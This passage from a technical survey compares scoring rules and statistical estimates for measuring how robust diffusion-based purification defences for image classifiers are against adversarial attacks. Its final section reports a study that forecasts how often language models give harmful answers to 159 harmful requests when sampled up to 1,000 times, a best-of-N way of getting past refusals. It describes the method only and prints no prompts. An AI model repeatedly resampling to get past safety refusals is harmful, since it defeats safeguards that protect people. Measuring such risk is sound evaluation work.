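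Their repair evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. A candidate with p = 0.1 will fail about two of the 20 runs and one with p = 0.8 about 16, so 20 runs are nearly always enough to tell them apart. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. The DDPM version of purification adds noise throughout denoising, while the DDIM version adds it only at the start.

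| Defence | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, repaired | 20-step PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM purification | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM purification | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The repair lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 to 11 points, to roughly the level under plain PGD. AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM version, five times as long as PGD, so Liu and colleagues used PGD for their main results. Kassis and colleagues describe the 20 evaluations as a strict test in which the attack succeeds if the defence fails even once, whereas Liu and colleagues describe them as a way to select the strongest image.

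### Scoring during the attack

Wang and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues both use strict scores that count a failure at any step of the attack, not just on the final image. Testing at every step takes almost no extra computation, because the attack needs fresh draws anyway to compute its next gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that the test is also fair in one respect, because each image is tested on draws that the attack did not use to create it.

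The difficulty is the number of chances. Suppose that an attack makes no progress at all and p stays at 0.005 for 100 steps of ten draws each. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 draws fails is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The image will almost certainly count as lost, although the defence gets it right 99.5 per cent of the time. Whether that is the correct verdict depends on what the attacker does:

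| What the attacker does | Submissions | Chance of success at p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the image from every step ten times | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| Prepares one image offline and submits it ten times | 10 | 4.9% |
| Prepares one image offline and submits it once | 1 | 0.5% |

Scoring at every step fits an attacker who sends each intermediate image to the live system. This is realistic for a spam filter that keeps no record of earlier messages, one of the cases Kassis and colleagues have in mind. But if the login system in Wang and colleagues' example blocks a user after ten failed attempts, the attacker would be locked out after the first step. A white-box attacker does not need to send intermediate images anyway, because the gradients come from a private copy of the defence. Even if allowed 1,000 submissions, this attacker would do better to finish the attack offline and send the strongest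 image 1,000 times.

Keeping the worst step can also distort the average score. Wang and colleagues used up to 150 steps. Suppose they keep the worst step separately for each image, with ten draws per step. An image with p = 0.1 throughout should score 90 per cent. But there is about an 85 per cent chance that at least four of the ten draws will fail at one or more of the 150 steps, which would reduce the recorded score to 60 per cent or less. A majority-vote score is much less sensitive to this when p is small. At p = 0.005, even 100 separate votes of 11 draws each would practically never produce a wrong majority.

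### Re-testing saved images

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* argues against scoring an attack by the first misclassified image, because this can overstate the attack's success. In an example from the paper, the loss at the first misclassification was far below its level after about 20 steps, so the image counted as a success was still weak. MEFA instead saves images during the attack and tests them in a separate stage afterwards, with either one new draw or 50. With 50 draws, it averages the network's outputs instead of taking a vote.

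The effect can be large. Kang, Song and Li earlier reported 46.88 per cent robust accuracy for a DiffPure-style defence under DiffAttack, their attack on purification. When *MEFA* reran the attack and re-tested the saved images, accuracy was 55.49 per cent with one draw and 61.57 per cent with 50. Some of the difference from the original figure may come from using other test images. Under MEFA's own attack, accuracy was 45.69 per cent with one draw and 42.75 per cent with 50.

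Extra draws raise the defence's accuracy against DiffAttack and lower it against MEFA's attack. Averaging many draws strengthens whichever answer the defence usually gives. This suggests that many of DiffAttack's saved images fooled the defence only on a minority of draws, while MEFA's attack produced more images that fooled it on over half. A vote or an average over many draws separates weak successes from strong ones, which a single draw hardly does.

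Re-testing models an attacker who prepares offline and submits once, so it does not directly estimate what an attacker could achieve by resubmitting. It can also overstate a defence's robustness if the attack program saved the wrong image. An early lucky draw lowers the measured robustness if the evaluator counts it as a success, but raises it if the attack stops there and the evaluator re-tests the saved image. AutoAttack's flaw is an example of the second error. Re-testing is therefore a fair measure of an attack's strength only if the attack continues past its first success.

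Which image the attack saves also matters. *MEFA* keeps the last image from PGD and the one with the highest loss from AutoAttack's version of PGD. As the examples of averaged losses showed, neither is necessarily the image with the highest p. An offline attacker could run a private copy of the defence many times on each candidate and keep the image on which it fails most often, as the repair by Liu and colleagues does with 20 runs.

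An evaluator who selects images this way needs new draws for the final score. Suppose 100 candidates all have p = 0.3 and each gets ten test runs. The chance that at least one candidate fails seven or more times, and so appears to have a failure probability of 0.7 or higher, is about two in three. An attacker who submits that candidate will still succeed only 30 per cent of the time. New draws take much less time than the attack. For a defence based on an energy-based model, *MEFA* reports 27 seconds per image for re-testing, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

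## What the rules report for diffusion purification

Published measurements of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from 70.64 per cent to below 20 per cent. The table shows its results under the main protocols. WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 are standard image classifiers with 28 and 70 layers. Gradient draws are the runs an attack averages over at each step, and scoring draws are the runs used to decide whether an image counts as lost.

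| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | Scoring draws | Rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 1 | Single draw | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 1 | Single draw | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 gradient draws | 1 | Single draw | 48.05% |
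| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 20 steps, 10 gradient draws | 20 on the final image | Strict | 30.86% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, up to 150 steps | 10 at every step | Average | 52.73% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, up to 150 steps | 10 at every step | Strict | 31.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 gradient draws | 10 at every step | Strict | 17.19% |
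| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 gradient draws | 10 at every step | Majority vote | 39.45% |
| *MEFA* | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack's PGD, 100 steps, 20 gradient draws | 1 on a saved image | Single draw | 45.69% |
| *MEFA* | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack's PGD, 100 steps, 20 gradient draws | 50 on a saved image | Averaged outputs | 42.75% |

The test sets are small. Kassis et al. used 256 images, *MEFA* used 510, and Nie et al. and Wang et al. each used 512. In a set of 256, one image changes the score by 0.39 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between rows means very little.

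Few pairs of rows differ in only one respect. The 48.05 and 30.86 per cent results share a classifier and a research group, but both the scoring and the attack changed between them. Scoring went from one draw to 20, while the attack went from ten steps with 128 gradient draws to 20 steps with ten gradient draws. Extra steps help the attacker and noisier gradients hinder it, so we can't tell how much of the 17-point fall comes from the scoring rule.

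### Better gradients under the same rule

With WideResNet-28-10 and one scoring draw, robust accuracy was 22.6 points lower in the evaluation by Kassis and colleagues than in the earlier one by Nie and colleagues. The classifier and scoring rule are the same, so nearly all of this drop must come from a stronger attack.

It is less clear how much of this comes from exact gradients. Liu and colleagues also computed exact gradients but measured 62.11 per cent, which Kassis and colleagues attribute to errors in the earlier code. Part of the 14-point difference may instead arise because AutoAttack accepts a single wrong answer. Fixing that flaw lowered Liu and colleagues' own figure to 56.25 per cent. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.8 per cent using PGD with approximate gradients, computed through a shortened version of the denoising.

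Two direct comparisons with that approximation favour exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues tested both on WideResNet-70-16, scoring by a vote of ten draws, and measured robust accuracy of 43.75 per cent with the approximation and 39.45 with exact gradients. The difference, which they call unequivocal proof, is 11 images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports a larger difference for PGD with one scoring draw, 50.39 per cent with the approximation and 43.53 with exact gradients. But the defence attacked with the approximation had a clean accuracy of only 80 per cent, apparently because the test also used the shortened denoising, so the two attacks were not tested on quite the same defence.

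Correcting the gradients greatly lowered the scores under the strict rule. DiffAttack adds a loss at each denoising step to the usual one. With this attack, Wang and colleagues found strict scores of 33.79 per cent for DiffPure and 37.70 per cent for GDMP, the guided purification method. Kassis and colleagues ran it with corrected gradients, also on WideResNet-70-16 with ten draws at every step, and found 15.63 per cent for DiffPure and 3.91 per cent for GDMP.

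GDMP probably fell further because earlier attacks had left out the gradient through its guidance. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this omission produced an error more than 10,000 times as large as the true gradient. For DiffPure, rounding the time steps was enough to produce an error about as large as the gradient itself. Errors this large could badly misdirect an attack, but a test on one image can't establish how often that happened.

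The apparent benefit of better gradients also depends on the rule. Kassis and colleagues compared exact gradients in AutoAttack with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), the cheap method that skips the purifier when computing gradients, again with ten draws on WideResNet-70-16:

| Defence and rule | BPDA | Exact gradients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, strict | 32.81% | 17.19% | 15.6 points |
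| DiffPure, majority vote | 72.27% | 39.45% | 32.8 points |
| GDMP, strict | 27.73% | 7.03% | 20.7 points |
| GDMP, majority vote | 53.52% | 16.80% | 36.7 points |

BPDA looks like a fairly good attack on DiffPure under the strict score, which counts an attack as successful if the defence fails on even one draw, but a poor attack under the majority-vote score.

### A large drop with two causes

MimicDiffusion, a newer purification defence, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. Its robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 was 92.67 per cent in the original evaluation. Kassis and colleagues included the missing guidance gradients, used 128 draws, and measured a strict score of 2.73 per cent and a majority-vote score of 25.78 per cent.

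Quoting 92.67 next to 2.73 mixes a better attack with a harsher rule, but the majority-vote score makes it possible to put a minimum on the contribution of the attack. An image that loses a vote had at most half of its draws right. If 25.78 per cent of images win their votes, then even if every draw on those images was right, the share of correct draws overall is at most

25.78 + 74.22 / 2 ≈ 62.9 per cent

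The average score against the new attack therefore cannot exceed 62.9 per cent, so the improved attack accounts for at least 30 points of the drop from the original figure. Its effect is probably larger, since the calculation assumes the best case for the defence on every image.

### Different rules for the same attack

Wang and colleagues scored each attack by both the average and the strict rule, using the same ten draws per image at each step. The classifier was WideResNet-70-16 throughout:

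| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, strict | GDMP, average | GDMP, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% | 52.83% | 37.70% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

Under the last three attacks, DiffPure is more robust than GDMP by the average score but less robust by the strict score. The invented defences A and B illustrated this kind of reversal. GDMP's failures are concentrated on fewer images, so more images never fail in ten draws. Some of the margins are small (the average scores under DiffHammer differ by less than a point), but the reversal appears under all three attacks.

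The reversal disappeared when the gradients were corrected. In the AutoAttack results of Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure beats GDMP under both rules, with 17.19 per cent against 7.03 on the strict score and 39.45 against 16.80 on the majority vote. GDMP's earlier lead on the strict score therefore probably came from attacks that handled its guidance badly. An evaluator who used only the strict rule in 2024 would have picked GDMP for a reason unrelated to resubmission.

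The gap between average and strict scores tends to shrink as attacks get stronger. Under DiffHammer, DiffPure's gap was 31.5 points at a budget of 4/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255. Many images that fail on only some draws under a weaker attack fail on nearly all draws under a stronger one, so they score about the same under both rules.

The gap between average and strict scores also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues also tested DiffPure on 256 pictures from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Under the DiffHammer attack at 4/255, it scored 38.36 per cent on average and 31.25 per cent under the strict rule, a gap of only seven points. Without an attack, the scores were 97.03 and 95.31 per cent. Repeated draws on these larger pictures mostly gave the same result, so it mattered less how the evaluator combined them.

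The choice of rule can also decide whether purification seems worth adding to a classifier that is already robust. In these experiments, a classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had 53.1 per cent robust accuracy on its own at 8/255. With likelihood maximisation (LM) purification in front of it, it scored 53.15 per cent on average and 39.26 per cent under the strict rule against BPDA. Purification therefore made no real difference to the average score but lowered the strict score to 14 points below the classifier's accuracy on its own. The 53.1 per cent may come from a different attack, but both scores with purification come from the same one, and they support opposite decisions about whether to use it.

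### How the gap between strict and majority scores varies

Kassis and colleagues reported strict and majority-vote scores for several combinations of defence and classifier, all under AutoAttack with exact gradients. They used ten draws and a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and eight draws and a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. Of the classifiers, WideResNet-50-2 is a convolutional network and DeiT-S is a small transformer.

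| Data and classifier | Defence | Strict | Majority vote | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% | 22.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 7.03% | 16.80% | 9.8 points |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 12.11% | 29.69% | 17.6 points |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 21.09% | 32.81% | 11.7 points |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 20.70% | 32.83% | 12.1 points |

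Both the difference and the ratio between the two scores vary, so no fixed correction would turn one score into the other. On CIFAR-10, the majority-vote score is about 2.3 or 2.4 times the strict score for both DiffPure and GDMP, but DiffPure's gap is more than twice GDMP's in percentage points. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, the ratio is 1.6 and the two defences are nearly tied under either rule.

Changing the classifier can affect one score much more than the other. Replacing WideResNet-50-2 with DeiT-S raises DiffPure's strict score on ImageNet by nine points but its majority-vote score by only three. The attack also affects the gap between the two scores. Under DiffAttack with the same corrected gradients, DiffPure with DeiT-S scored 25.00 per cent strict and 42.21 per cent by majority vote, a gap of 17 points instead of 12.

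The gap between the majority-vote and strict scores also grows with the number of draws. On CIFAR-10, GDMP's gap was 9.8 points with ten draws and 27.3 points with 128. Its strict score fell slightly, from 7.03 to 5.47 per cent, while its majority-vote score rose by about 16 points. The attack in the 128-draw evaluation also used more gradient draws.

The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so it can also stop at different images under the two rules. The gaps therefore include the rule's effect on both the attack and the counting.

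### Comparisons that mix rules

Scoring may explain part of one of the largest gradient effects that Kassis and colleagues claim. They compare their 30.86 per cent for DiffPure with the 56.25 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured using the repaired AutoAttack, and they attribute the 25-point difference to better gradients. But their figure is a strict score over 20 draws, whereas the repaired AutoAttack seems to have used its 20 runs only to select the strongest image.

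The 56.25 per cent score was almost equal to the score under plain PGD. If it had required 20 correct draws in a row, it should have been much lower, unless the attack was far weaker. The same doubt applies to GDMP, for which Kassis and colleagues compare 40.97 per cent with their own 10.55 per cent. Their gradients may well be better, but these pairs of scores do not show by how much.

In the comparison of one, ten and 128 votes, the robust accuracies for one draw (35.16 per cent for DiffPure and 8.59 per cent for GDMP) are identical to those that Kassis and colleagues report elsewhere for 20 draws on the final image with the same classifier. With 256 images, one match could easily be chance, but two are suspicious. One set of results may have been copied into the wrong table, in which case the improvement from one vote to ten is uncertain. The comparison between ten votes and 128 doesn't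 depend on these figures.

### When more draws lower the score

*MEFA* compares the output of one draw with the average output of 50 draws, under both weak and strong attacks. All results below use WideResNet-28-10 and the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. DDPM purification is a discrete-step version of diffusion purification, and the energy-based defence refines each image through 1,500 small noisy steps.

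| Defence | Attack | One draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DiffPure | PGD, exact gradients | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DDPM purification | BPDA | 70.98% | 76.47% |
| DDPM purification | PGD, exact gradients | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based | BPDA | 44.14% | 49.80% |
| Energy-based | PGD, exact gradients | 8.43% | 6.08% |

Extra draws raised accuracy against BPDA and lowered it against PGD for all three defences. The failure probability p explains this. With two classes, a large vote adds p to the expected score of an image with p below one half, and takes away 1 − p from that of an image with p above it. Over S images, the change is

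(1/S) · [ Σ pⱼ over images with pⱼ < ½ − Σ (1 − pⱼ) over images with pⱼ > ½ ]

Suppose a weak attack leaves 80 of 100 images at p = 0.1 and 20 at p = 0.8. One draw gives an expected accuracy of 76 per cent, and a majority vote over many draws gives 80. If a stronger attack leaves 20 images at p = 0.1 and 80 at p = 0.8, one draw gives 34 per cent and the vote gives 20. The formula only approximates *MEFA*'s results because *MEFA* averages outputs instead of counting votes.

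Against BPDA, the energy-based defence failed on more than half of single draws, yet voting over extra draws raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The average score therefore cannot predict whether voting will raise or lower accuracy. Voting can raise it here if some images fail on nearly every draw, and so have little accuracy to lose, while others fail on a sizeable minority of draws and are corrected by the vote. It can also do so if the wrong answers are divided among several labels, so that the true label leads with less than half of the draws.

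An attack with exact gradients can still be weak in this sense if its budget is small. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.00 per cent with one draw and 77.65 per cent with 50. Extra draws lowered the energy-based defence's measured accuracy under a strong attack, but on unattacked images they raised it from 75.88 to 84.51 per cent, the largest gain of any defence.

These effects are small compared with the effect of the gradients. With 50 draws each, the energy-based defence kept 49.80 per cent accuracy against BPDA and 6.08 per cent against PGD. An earlier evaluation of this type of defence reported 54.90 per cent using BPDA and 150 draws. More draws would not have corrected that figure, because for most of the vulnerable images the attack had left the chance of a correct classification on each draw above one half. However, *MEFA* retrained the model with a smoother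 activation function to make exact gradients useful, so the 6.08 per cent applies to the retrained network, not the original.

### Agreement between the recent evaluations

*MEFA*, from May 2026, partly checks the earlier work by Kassis and colleagues. With WideResNet-28-10 and one scoring draw, it reports 43.53 per cent for DiffPure under plain PGD and 45.69 per cent under AutoAttack's version of PGD, close to the 48.05 per cent from Kassis and colleagues. On ImageNet with WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255, *MEFA* reports 33 per cent with one draw and 34 per cent with 50, while Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69 per cent with a majority vote over eight draws. *MEFA*'s ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

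The two evaluations seem to conflict on whether extra draws help DiffPure under a strong attack. In *MEFA*, accuracy fell from 45.69 to 42.75 per cent with 50 draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues found that it rose from 39.45 to 47.72 per cent with 128 votes instead of ten. A likely reason is that the attack in *MEFA* continues after its first success and can push p well above one half, while Kassis and colleagues stop theirs at the first wrong vote.

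If this explanation is right, a defender should not count on the eight-point gain from larger votes against an attacker who keeps improving an image after it first fools the classifier. The classifiers differed, and *MEFA* averaged outputs instead of counting votes, so settling the question would require scoring the same attack under both protocols. *MEFA* also did not compute a strict score, so it supports the single-draw result of Kassis and colleagues but does not test their 17.19 per cent figure.

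### An attack with a different limit

Kassis and colleagues call their smooth attack on votes a low-frequency attack. On CIFAR-10, with majority votes over 128 draws, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73 and 3.13 per cent on the two WideResNet classifiers, and GDMP's to 0 and 0.39 per cent. On ImageNet, with votes over eight draws, no combination of defence and classifier kept more than 0.39 per cent accuracy. Adversarial training did not help, as DiffPure with an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 0.78 per cent.

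These figures are not directly comparable with the others in this section because the attack limits LPIPS distance instead of limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 or 4/255. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a neural network and is meant to follow human judgements of similarity. A smooth change can alter many pixels by more than 8/255 and still have a low LPIPS distance.

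With WideResNet-70-16 and 128 votes, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 47.72 per cent under the ordinary attack and 3.13 per cent under the low-frequency one. The attacks differ in both their search method and the changes they permit, so the 45-point drop can't be attributed to either difference alone. Running the ordinary attack under the low-frequency attack's LPIPS limit would separate the two effects.

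Kassis and colleagues did not run a new study with human viewers to check whether the changes are invisible. They took their LPIPS threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and published example images. They found that StAdv, an older attack that shifts pixels, could also defeat the vote, but it obviously damaged ImageNet pictures. A vote that withstands changes of 8/255 may therefore offer almost no protection when the attacker only has to keep the picture looking natural.

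## How many draws an evaluation needs

Most published results for diffusion purification rest on ten draws per image or fewer and on a few hundred images. Whether that is enough depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that an image has a failure probability p of 0.3 and that there are two classes. Its expected credit is:

| Draws | Average | Strict | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
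| 5 | 70% | 16.8% | 83.7% |
| 21 | 70% | 0.06% | 97.4% |

With one draw, the three rules give the same score, but more draws lower this image's strict score and raise its majority-vote score. An evaluator who makes five draws when the attacker has 21 tries will give this image a strict score of 17 per cent, when it should be almost zero. Under majority voting, using too few draws can make the score too low or too high. Testing a 21-vote system with five votes understates its accuracy on this image but overstates it on an image with p = 0.7, which is classified correctly in 16.3 per cent of five-draw votes and only 2.6 per cent of 21-draw votes.

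### Estimating survival over M tries

Wang and colleagues analyse the strict case in Theorem 2. An evaluator makes N draws on one attacked image to estimate (1 − p)^M, the chance that the image survives M tries, where p is its chance of failing a single try. They prove that an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average whatever p is, exists only if N is at least M. They also prove that with M draws or fewer, substituting the observed failure rate for p gives an estimate that is too high on average.

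The evaluator needs at least M draws. With N draws, the probability of each possible number of failures is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, so the expected value of any estimate based on that number is too. The target, (1 − p)^M, has degree M. If M is larger than N, the expected value cannot equal the target for every p.

When N is at least M, the unbiased estimate comes from a simple idea. Suppose that c of the N draws failed. Any M of the N draws are a fair sample of what an attacker with M tries would meet, so the evaluator can look at every possible choice of M draws and count the share that contains no failure:

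C(N − c, M) / C(N, M)

The numerator is the number of ways to choose M draws from the correct ones, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose M from all N. With ten draws, one failure and M = 5, this gives C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126/252 = 0.50. Using the observed failure rate of 0.1 directly would instead give 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. When M equals N, the formula gives 1 if no draw failed and 0 otherwise, which is the ordinary strict rule.

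*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same estimator, used there for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With 50 draws per image, an evaluator can use the estimator to report survival for every number of tries from one to 50. The same approach works for majority votes. If eight of 20 draws failed and there are two classes, about 70 per cent of all possible sets of five draws have a correct majority. This is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a five-vote system is correct.

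The plug-in estimate is too high on average because the curve (1 − p)^M bends upwards. For an image with p = 0.1, observed failure rates of 0 and 0.2 are equally far from the true rate, but they give five-try survival estimates of 100 and 33 per cent, which average 66 per cent, while the true figure is 59. The bias shrinks as N grows but remains after N reaches M. For the same image and five tries, the estimate averages 90 per cent from one draw, 65 per cent from ten and about 60 per cent from 50.

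For a single image, the plug-in estimate can nevertheless be more accurate. In the ten-draw example, its typical error is about 29 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unbiased estimate, which varies more from one set of draws to the next. Averaged over 500 such images, the unbiased estimate is more accurate. The random errors largely cancel, which reduces its typical error to about 1.5 points, but the plug-in estimate keeps its bias of six points.

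Wang and colleagues also tested the plug-in estimate experimentally. They imagined a laboratory whose face-recognition lock allows five attempts, and estimated the risk over those five attempts from one to ten draws. One draw clearly understated the risk, two gave very variable estimates, and the estimates stabilised from about five draws onwards.

All of this assumes that the draws are independent and that the evaluator makes them after choosing the image.

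### The mixed results for DiffPure

The bias matters only for images with p strictly between 0 and 1. For DiffPure, Wang and colleagues put the share of such images at 46.3 per cent, the proportion that gave mixed results over ten draws. The real share is probably higher, because an image with p = 0.05 has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten draws and so looking the same as one that never fails.

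The two DiffPure figures used to illustrate the bias contradict the accompanying text. According to the text, one draw overestimates robustness over ten tries by 17.9 per cent. But the figures given are 41.7 per cent for the one-draw estimate and 59.6 per cent for the true value, which would make it an underestimate. The labels are most likely swapped. Alternatively, both figures could be the attacker's success rates, so that the estimated robustness would be 58.3 per cent and the true robustness 40.4 per cent. The gap is 17.9 points on either reading.

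Neither reading of the pair matches DiffPure's scores in the paper's main results, and the pair is too unclear to quote as a measurement of DiffPure. An error of this size is still believable, because the average and strict scores in the main results are 19.9 points apart.

### Draws per image and number of images

A score can be wrong because the evaluator made too few draws on each image or because the images happened to be unusually easy or hard. For an average score over S randomly chosen images with N draws each, the variance is

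(1/S) · [ Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / N ]

The term Var(p) measures how much the failure probability varies between images, and extra draws don't reduce it. Suppose that a quarter of images never fail, a quarter always fail and half have p = 0.5. With 256 images, the standard error is 3.1 points with one draw per image, 2.3 with ten and 2.2 with 50 or more. With 1,000 images and one draw each, it is 1.6 points.

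*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* isolates the first kind of error by repeating an evaluation of DiffPure three times on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images. The scores are robust accuracy, based on the average output over the stated number of draws:

| Draws per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 points |
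| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 points |

Each image counts for 1.67 points, so the trials with 50 draws got 33, 34 and 35 images right. The variation fell, as theory predicts, but three trials give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true variation were the same with one draw as with 50, a fall this large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven.

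The 1.67 points also leave out the variation from the choice of images. A different random set of 60 would typically move a score of 57 per cent by about 6.4 points, however many draws the evaluator made. Reporting "56.67 ± 1.67 per cent" as DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would therefore greatly overstate the precision.

For a strict or majority-vote score s, where each image counts as either kept or lost, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

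s ± 1.96 · √( s(1 − s) / S )

The majority-vote score of 39.45 per cent that Kassis and colleagues measured for DiffPure on 256 images has a standard error of 3.05 points, which gives an interval of about six points either way. This formula works badly near 0 or 100 per cent. At exactly zero it gives an interval of no width, as if 256 images could prove that no image would ever survive. The score interval, one of the standard alternatives that Kazdan and colleagues mention, avoids this. Applied to several results from the same evaluation, it gives:

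| Result on 256 images | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, majority vote | 39.45% | 33.7 to 45.6% |
| DiffPure, strict | 17.19% | 13.1 to 22.3% |
| GDMP, strict | 7.03% | 4.5 to 10.8% |
| GDMP, majority vote, low-frequency attack | 0% | 0 to 1.5% |

These intervals reflect only the random choice of images. They apply to a fixed attack, and a better attack has often lowered a score by more than 20 points.

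Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many images. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the interval around 39.45 per cent would be about one point either way. But the evaluation would take 90 days at 13 minutes per image, the time *MEFA* reports for an energy-based defence. Re-testing saved images is much faster, so once an evaluator has run the attack, there is little reason to limit the number of scoring draws. More draws can't make up for a small test set, though.

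When two defences are tested on the same images, comparing them image by image is more precise than comparing their confidence intervals. Suppose one defence scores ten images more than another out of 256, a lead of 3.9 points. If both score around 40 per cent and the evaluator treats the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if the defences disagree on only 20 images, with the leader winning 15 and the other five, the standard error is 1.7 points and the lead is probably real. Readers cannot make this comparison when a paper publishes only total scores.

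The number of draws made during the attack also affects the score. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, using five draws per step instead of ten weakened the attack and raised the average score of likelihood maximisation (LM) purification by 7.5 points. Using 20 instead of ten lowered it by only 0.5. For DiffPure, using five draws raised the average score by 1.4 points, and using 20 lowered it by the same amount.

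### Forecasting more tries than the evaluator made

If the attacker may try 1,000 times and the evaluator can make only 100 draws, no unbiased estimate exists. The evaluator has to assume something about how p varies between images, and the answer depends almost entirely on images with very small p. Images with p = 0.05 and p = 0.5 both have practically no chance of surviving 1,000 tries, but an image with p = 0.001 survives 37 per cent of the time.

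Two defences might each fail on 60 per cent of images on nearly every draw. On the other 40 per cent, the first never fails and the second fails with probability p = 0.001 per draw. Over 100 draws, their strict scores would be 40 and 36.2 per cent, too close to tell apart with 256 images. Over 1,000 draws, the scores would be 40 and 14.7 per cent, and over 10,000 the second defence's score would be almost zero.

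The usual way to forecast is a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each input has its own fixed p, that draws on the same input are independent, and that the values of p follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The evaluator counts the failures on each input and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show that expected survival over M tries is then approximately

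C · M^(−α)

for large M, where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent α describes the distribution near p = 0. A small α means that many inputs have a tiny p, so survival falls slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.) Multiplying the number of tries by ten multiplies survival by 10^(−α), which is 0.50 for α = 0.3 and 0.32 for α = 0.5. A strict score of 30 per cent over 100 tries would therefore fall to about 15 per cent over 1,000 in the first case and 9.5 per cent in the second.

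DiffPure's predicted strict score beyond ten draws depends heavily on the assumed distribution of p across images. A beta distribution with α of about 0.26 and β of about 0.19 reproduces both of its scores under DiffHammer, an average of 42.54 per cent and a strict score of 22.66 per cent over ten draws. That distribution implies a strict score of about 12 per cent over 100 draws and 7 per cent over 1,000. But the same two scores also fit a defence that never fails on 22.66 per cent of images and fails on about three draws in four on the rest, and its strict score would stay at 22.66 per cent however many draws were added. Counting the failures on each image would help rule out some distributions, but ten draws cannot show whether an image that passed them all has a p of zero or of 0.001.

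Feng and colleagues allow for a share π of inputs that never fail (p = 0), so survival levels off at π instead of falling to zero. This fits more kinds of data, but the evaluator has to estimate π from the inputs that have shown no failures, which carry the least information about p.

Draws on the right inputs help most. If N is large, the plug-in estimate of survival for one input has a standard error of about

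M · √( p(1 − p)^(2M−1) / N )

which is largest at p = 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for 1,000 tries. Extra draws on an input that has already failed several times are nearly worthless for the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new draw to the input with the fewest failures so far, choosing the one with the fewest draws if several are tied. They prove that the beta-binomial fit remains valid when draws are unevenly distributed in this way. The method improved forecasts clearly on artificial data containing a few very hard cases, but they could not easily separate its benefit from that of the better model on real data.

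### How accurate the forecasts have been

Feng and colleagues tested these forecasts on language models, which can answer the same request differently each time. They used 159 harmful requests that a model should refuse and counted any harmful answer as a failure. From 100 draws per request, they forecast the share of requests that would produce at least one failure in 1,000 tries, then compared the forecast with the measured result. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and automatic grader. The plug-in estimate had a mean error of 12.04 points and understated the attacker's success in 11 of the 12 combinations, as expected from Theorem 2.

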